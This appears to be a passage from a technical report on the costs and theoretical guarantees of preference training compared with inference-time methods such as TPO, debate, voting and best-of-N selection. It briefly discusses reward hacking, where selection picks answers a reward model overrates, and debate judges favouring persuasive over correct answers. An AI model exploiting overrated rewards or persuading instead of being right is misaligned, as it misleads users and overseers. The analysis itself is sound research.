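| Route | PFLOPs before the first query | Extra PFLOPs per query | Queries after which DPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72,840 | 0 | – |
| TPO on every query | 0 | 8.7 | 8,300 |
| TPO on one query in ten | 0 | 0.87 | 83,000 |
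| A stored prompt of 1,250 tokens | about 2,300 | 0.18 | about 400,000 |

The last row assumes a search of about 4,000 trial runs, close to GEPA's average in the experiments described earlier, and a prompt as long as the one GEPA wrote for mathematics. The table compares only the price of each route, and the routes won't produce equally good answers. It shows that a reusable prompt costs far less to run than a critique of every answer, and caching would reduce that cost further.

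The developer has to train again each time preferences change, so which method is cheaper depends on how many queries arrive between changes. A company that revises its guidelines every month and gets 1,000 queries a week would handle about 4,300 queries per version, and TPO would be cheaper. At 10,000 queries a week, training would be cheaper even with monthly changes. Inference-time methods have a strong advantage when each user has separate preferences, since few people will ask one assistant 8,000 questions before their preferences change.

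Adapting TPO to new preferences requires retraining or replacing its reward model, which reflects the old ones. A loop guided by a written principle, as in Constitutional AI, avoids this because the developer can edit the principle.

A developer who can't train a model's weights can use a stored prompt, use a feedback loop, or move to an open model that they can train. At high volume the move may pay for itself, especially if a small trained model can replace a large one that needs several calls per answer. At low volume, or for a few difficult queries a day, extra calls are almost certainly cheaper than a training project.

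## What can be guaranteed about the result?

Researchers have proved theorems about self-correction, debate, voting and selection by a reward model. Each theorem describes a simplified version of a language model, so its practical value depends on how well real models fit that description.

### Self-correction with scored answers

Wang and colleagues, who used self-checks to defend models against jailbreaks, also proved that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) can improve a guess by using scored answers in its prompt. The proof uses linear regression instead of language. A question is a vector $x$ of length 1, and the right answer is $W^*x$ for some hidden matrix $W^*$. The prompt contains several answers and a critic's score for each, but not the right answer. The model starts from a guess $\hat{y}$.

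In preference training, a developer would turn the scores into a Bradley–Terry loss and take a step of gradient descent. With a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, that step changes the guess to

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \hat{y} + 2\eta\,\beta_l\,(y_w - y_l), \qquad \beta_l = \frac{e^{-\lVert \hat{y}-y_l\rVert^2}}{e^{-\lVert \hat{y}-y_w\rVert^2}+e^{-\lVert \hat{y}-y_l\rVert^2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta_l$ is close to 1 when the guess is much nearer the worse answer. By the theorem, some set of weights makes a single attention layer perform exactly this step as it processes the prompt. An attention layer lets each part of the text draw on other parts through components called heads. One head picks out the answer with the highest score, and a second averages the answers according to how close they are to the guess. Ranking $N$ answers takes $N-1$ such layers, each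 with a third head and a further processing stage. Each layer handles the best remaining answer and then hides it from the next layer.

Suppose the guess is 3, the better answer is 5, the worse one is 2, and $\eta = 0.1$. The guess moves to 3.57. If the critic swaps the two scores, the guess moves to 2.97, away from the better answer. The model follows the critic's ranking whether or not it is right, so the theorem does not protect against a bad critic.

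The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Transformers learned to use scores of this kind in experiments on synthetic data, but a chatbot's training is very different. The critic in the theorem gives numerical scores, so the result doesn't cover written comments either.

Even with a perfect critic, reducing the preference loss can move the guess past the right answer. If the right answer in the example is 4, repeated steps move the guess past 4 and eventually past 5, though more and more slowly. With only two answers, the loss keeps falling however far the guess moves away from the worse one. Scored answers on both sides of the right answer can prevent this.

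### Why debate may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a tally of votes for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. After every round it adds one vote for each answer it has read, including its own. If $a$ of its $S$ votes are for the right answer, and $c$ of the $n$ answers it reads are right, its new belief in the right answer is

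$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{a + c}{S + n}$$

If five identical agents each have 4 of their 10 votes on the right answer, on average two of them will answer correctly, so the expected new belief is $(4+2)/(10+5) = 6/15$, which is still 0.4. The belief would rise to 0.6 if all five answered correctly and fall to 0.27 if none did. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

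The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It also holds when an agent reads only its own earlier answers, so repeated self-revision is neutral in this model too. For agents that differ, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a measure of the whole group's belief.

The theorem's model of debate leaves out the arguments. An agent that only counts answers ignores whether one of them comes with a valid proof, so it has no tendency to move toward the truth. The theorem shows that counting alone isn't enough to make debate useful. It doesn't establish that real language models only count, and in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, models did respond to the quality of the reasoning.

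The theorem also concerns the average belief of one agent, not the accuracy of the final vote. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. A vote on their opening answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 67.5% of the time, because all five have added the same answers to their tallies and are now more likely to be wrong together.

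### What a vote guarantees

Choi and colleagues also prove a bound for voting. Suppose $N$ agents answer independently, there are $K$ possible answers, and the right one is more probable than any other by a margin of at least $\Delta$. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \;\geq\; 1 - e^{-(s-1)^2}, \qquad s = \Delta\sqrt{N/K}$$

With four options and a margin of 0.2, the bound applies only above 100 voters. The table compares it with the actual accuracy if each voter chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, with ties broken at random:

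| Voters | Guaranteed by the theorem | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 40% |
| 5 | – | 51% |
| 9 | – | 60% |
| 100 | – | about 99% |
| 400 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The theorem shows that a large enough vote will almost always be right, even if most individual answers are wrong. But it gives no guarantee for the groups of three to nine that developers normally use, and for larger groups, the accuracy it guarantees is far below what they actually achieve.

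A second version of the theorem applies to any number of voters who are each right more than half the time, but its guarantee is also weak for small groups. For five voters who are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only a 9.5% chance that the majority is right, while the true chance is 68%.

Both versions need independent voters. Repeated samples from one model on one prompt are independent because each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Both versions also assume that the right answer is the most probable one. This assumption is riskier because it fails on questions where the model is more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

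After a debate, the answers are no longer independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, calculate how much a correlation of $\rho$ between voters reduces the effective size of the group:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation between voters is 0.2, nine voters are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more voters cannot raise this effective number, $N_{\text{eff}}$, above five. Liu and colleagues bound the error by $K/(N_{\text{eff}}\Delta^2)$, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Delta$ is the margin. With four options and a margin of 0.2, the bound is useful only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds 100, which requires a correlation below 0.01.

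Using different models doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Kohli which found that panels of model judges have far fewer effective votes than members, because their errors are correlated.

### What would make debate helpful?

Debate improves beliefs on average only if something gives right answers more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried to do this by favoring the majority's answer. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in another they switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. With two exchanges, these changes raised debate's average accuracy to about 76%, slightly below the 76.9% of a vote without debate.

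Another possibility is to have agents attach a confidence score to each answer and count confident answers more heavily, as in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that the agents are identical, that they all read one another's answers, and that confidence tends to be higher for right answers. Under these assumptions, expected belief in the right answer rises during the debate.

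The agent with 4 of its 10 votes on the right answer starts with a belief of 0.4 in that answer. Suppose two of the five answers it reads are right. If each right answer counts as 0.8 of a vote and each wrong one as 0.4, its belief rises to $5.6/12.8$, or about 0.44. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, the weights swap and its belief falls to about 0.36.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to state better-calibrated confidence and to use other agents' scores. Across six benchmarks, debate with a trained Qwen2.5 7B beat a majority vote by an average of 1.3 points. The debate ran for five rounds among five agents, but the vote used only their opening answers. This is stronger evidence for training models to debate than for debate as an alternative to training.

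They also chose more varied opening answers by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most. For Qwen, this increased the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79% to 91%. Their theorem assumes that debates succeed at least as often when they start with more distinct answers. This may be false for easy questions. If seven of the ten samples are right and the other three give three different wrong answers, the selected five contain at most two right answers.

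**Private critique** means an agent's own judgement of what it has read, separate from the number of peers behind each answer. Liu and colleagues add it to Choi and colleagues' model as extra votes. Suppose critique adds five votes in each round. An agent whose belief is 0.4 would place two of them on the right answer if its critique told it nothing new. If it places three there, its expected belief becomes

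$$\frac{4 + 2 + 3}{10 + 5 + 5} = 0.45$$

Later rounds help less because the tally keeps growing. With the same advantage of one vote per round, belief rises to 0.48 after the second round and 0.51 after the third. In general, the proven gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Critique that is worse than the agent's existing belief lowers accuracy.

The theorem assumes that critique is useful. Liu and colleagues try to make it useful by training a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. As with confidence, the guarantee depends on a skill that may itself require training.

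Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present a more optimistic theorem in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They conclude that debate is more accurate than a vote on the opening answers, under certain assumptions. They suppose that each answer reflects an underlying interpretation of the question, and that agents update their beliefs about which interpretation is right. The true interpretation must be the best guide to the right answer, and at least one opening response must fit it better than any other interpretation. The agents' responses must also be independent given the interpretation.

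The independence assumption is hard to defend after the first round, since agents may copy one another. The step leading to the main theorem also needs a further condition to support its conclusion that agents do better after reading any set of responses that includes one favouring the true interpretation than after reading any set that includes none.

One good argument isn't enough to make the true interpretation the more likely one if the other responses are sufficiently misleading. Suppose two interpretations are equally likely at first. One response is twice as likely under the true interpretation, but four others are each twice as likely under the false one. The odds of the true interpretation become $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$, a probability of 11%. Five responses that favour neither interpretation would leave the probability at 50%.

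Debate scored higher than the vote in most of Hu and colleagues' tests on text, but lower in some. With Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, debate scored 74.0% and the vote scored 81.8%, so the theorem's assumptions must have failed there. The theorem also compares debate only with the opening vote, which uses much less compute, and not with a vote that uses as much compute as debate.

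Yoa and colleagues argue that Choi's and Hu's theorems describe different situations, and that a system should hold a debate only when a correction is likely. For their system, LASE, they prove that accuracy exceeds the leader's accuracy alone by at least

$$u\,\rho_s\,\delta$$

where $u$ is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, $\rho_s$ is the chance that a consulted agent then supplies a good argument, and $\delta$ is the gain from reading one. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is 3 points. But the proof assumes that good arguments help and that consultation does no harm when they are absent, which is much of what a developer would want to establish.

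### Debate before a judge

The theory of debate for oversight is about what a limited judge could verify with help from two much stronger debaters. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a written solution is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

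For example, if one debater gives a false total for a million numbers, the other can ask for the totals of the two halves. At least one of those totals must also be false, or they won't add up to the claimed total. The honest debater picks a half with a false total and asks for the totals of its two halves. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is over a single number, which the judge can look up.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Prompted language models don't meet either condition. An honest model may fail to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one. Many questions also don't break down into steps that a judge can check. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in the debates between prompted models that this report describes.

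### Choosing answers with an imperfect reward model

The theory is more detailed for best-of-$N$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an unobservable true reward, and a reward model that estimates it. The paper measures regret, which is how much true reward a method loses compared with some better policy $\pi^*$. Two quantities limit how small the regret can be.

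The first is $\varepsilon$, the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the model's answers to a prompt. The second is coverage, which measures how readily the model produces the answers that $\pi^*$ would give:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A lower $C$ means better coverage. If $\pi^*$ always gives a particular answer and the model gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100.

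Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method there are cases in which its regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C = 100$, this lower bound is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. More samples can't remove this loss, because it comes from not knowing which high scores are mistakes. Raising the model's chance of giving the good answer from 1% to 4% halves the lower bound.

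For best-of-$N$, they prove the following bound, up to a constant factor and provided $N$ is large enough relative to $C$:

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term is the risk of not sampling a good answer, and the second is the risk of choosing an answer that the reward model overrates. Quadrupling $N$ divides the first term by four but doubles the second. In some constructed cases, the loss from overrated answers does grow this way, so the second term is not just a product of a loose bound. This risk is the selection version of the reward hacking described earlier.

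Even with the best $N$, best-of-$N$ can't always reach the limit. In the worst case, cutting the reward model's error by a factor of eight cuts the regret by a factor of only about four, whereas an optimal method would cut it by eight. Best-of-$N$ can come close to the limit under a stricter condition, that the model assigns a reasonable probability to every answer $\pi^*$ might choose.

Huang and colleagues also propose a method that does reach the limit, up to a constant, called InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of always taking the highest score, it samples answers from

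$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat{r}(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score, $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is. An answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Once $\beta$ is fixed, the bound doesn't get worse as $N$ increases.

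In the earlier example, the reward model scores one absurd answer 10 points too high, and the language model produces that answer once in 10,000 tries. This method would return the absurd answer 0.11% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but every time with $\beta = 0.001$. The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually don't know.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) derives upper bounds on regret which suggest that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores are distributed. If high scores are rare, a cautious method may pass over an outstanding answer, so something closer to best-of-$N$ is better. If many answers score near the maximum, caution gives more protection against overrated ones. The paper's method estimates the distribution for each prompt and adjusts its selection rule. The theory assumes a particular shape for the distribution and compares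 upper bounds, so it doesn't prove which method will do better on a real prompt.

These theorems apply to independent samples from a fixed model and prompt, so they don't directly apply to TPO, which uses critique to change the prompt between batches. Critique could improve coverage by making good answers more likely, but it could also steer the model toward answers the reward model overrates.

### When the reward is unknown or preferences conflict

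The bounds above take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a system can learn from examples alone to select good answers. They assume that every answer is either good or bad, that the true rule for telling them apart belongs to a known class of rules, and that the starting model gives a good answer with probability at least $\gamma$ on essentially every prompt. The system learns from prompts that each have several answers, labeled good or bad.

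Learning is provably possible exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. A class of rules for judging answers has dimension at least $d$ if there are $d$ pairs of answers, each pair to some prompt, such that the class contains a rule for every way of labelling one answer in each pair good and the other bad. If such pairs exist for arbitrarily large $d$, the dimension is infinite, and there are always rules that fit the past examples but disagree about new cases.

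The learner also needs enough answers to choose from. To have a good one in the batch with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it is enough to sample

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that means 47 answers. The theorem shows what can be learned in principle, but not that the amount of data needed is practical. It also assumes that labels are perfectly consistent and that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. If the model never produces a good answer to some kind of question, $\gamma$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

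Human preferences may not fit a single score. In a group of people, a majority may prefer answer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A. Any score would have to rank one answer first, even though most people prefer another to it. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. In this example, if the majorities are equally large, the mixture picks each answer a third of the time.

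Their Best-of-Nash method samples $N$ answers, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and calculates the best mixture. They measure the result by its duality gap, which is zero for a perfect mixture and can't exceed one. With enough samples, they prove that

$$\text{gap} \leq 3\,\varepsilon\,C_{\text{uni}}, \qquad N \geq 4\,C_{\text{uni}}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error, and $C_{\text{uni}}$ is the worst coverage over every possible policy. The paper also proves that no method can do better than this in general, apart from the constant.

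The difficulty is $C_{\text{uni}}$, which equals one divided by the probability of the model's least likely answer. Suppose a question has 20 answers, each with a probability of 5%, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The theorem then requires 424 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.6, which means that people would prefer any other answer to the method's at most 80% of the time. For ordinary text, where some answers are extremely unlikely, the bound guarantees nothing. The method may still work well, and in summarisation experiments it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

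### What preference training guarantees

Preference training doesn't offer a stronger general guarantee. The exact RLHF solution given earlier is optimal only according to the reward model's scores, so it can be bad if those scores are wrong. The formula also holds only if training finds the best possible model, which gradient descent on a large network may not do.

Huang and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that training can reach the same limit as InferenceTimePessimism if it uses a chi-squared penalty instead of the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty. With the usual penalty, even the exact solution can fail to reach that limit, whatever the value of $\beta$. The absurd answer would appear 0.11% of the time with the chi-squared penalty at $\beta = 1$, compared with the 69% calculated earlier for the usual penalty. The two penalties use $\beta$ slightly differently, but the chi-squared penalty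 grows much faster when training makes a rare answer common.

Guarantees about how much data training needs also depend on simplifying assumptions. Hanneke and colleagues note that many of these results require rewards or models with a simple mathematical form. They also describe a 2026 result by Joshi and colleagues for a system that learns from one good answer per prompt. If the true rule for judging answers is on a finite list of $R$ candidates, the shortfall from $m$ examples is at most proportional to $\ln(R)/m$. The list can be long, because $\ln(R)$ is only about 14 for a million candidates, but it must be known to contain the true rule.

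In general, theory gives little reason to prefer either training or inference-time selection. Both depend on an accurate reward model and a starting model that can already produce good answers. The case for inference-time methods is much stronger when a reliable checker is available. A system that returns only proofs accepted by a sound proof assistant may fail to find a proof, but it can't return an invalid one. Training the model on the same checks would make valid proofs more likely, but wouldn't by itself prevent invalid ones from being returned.
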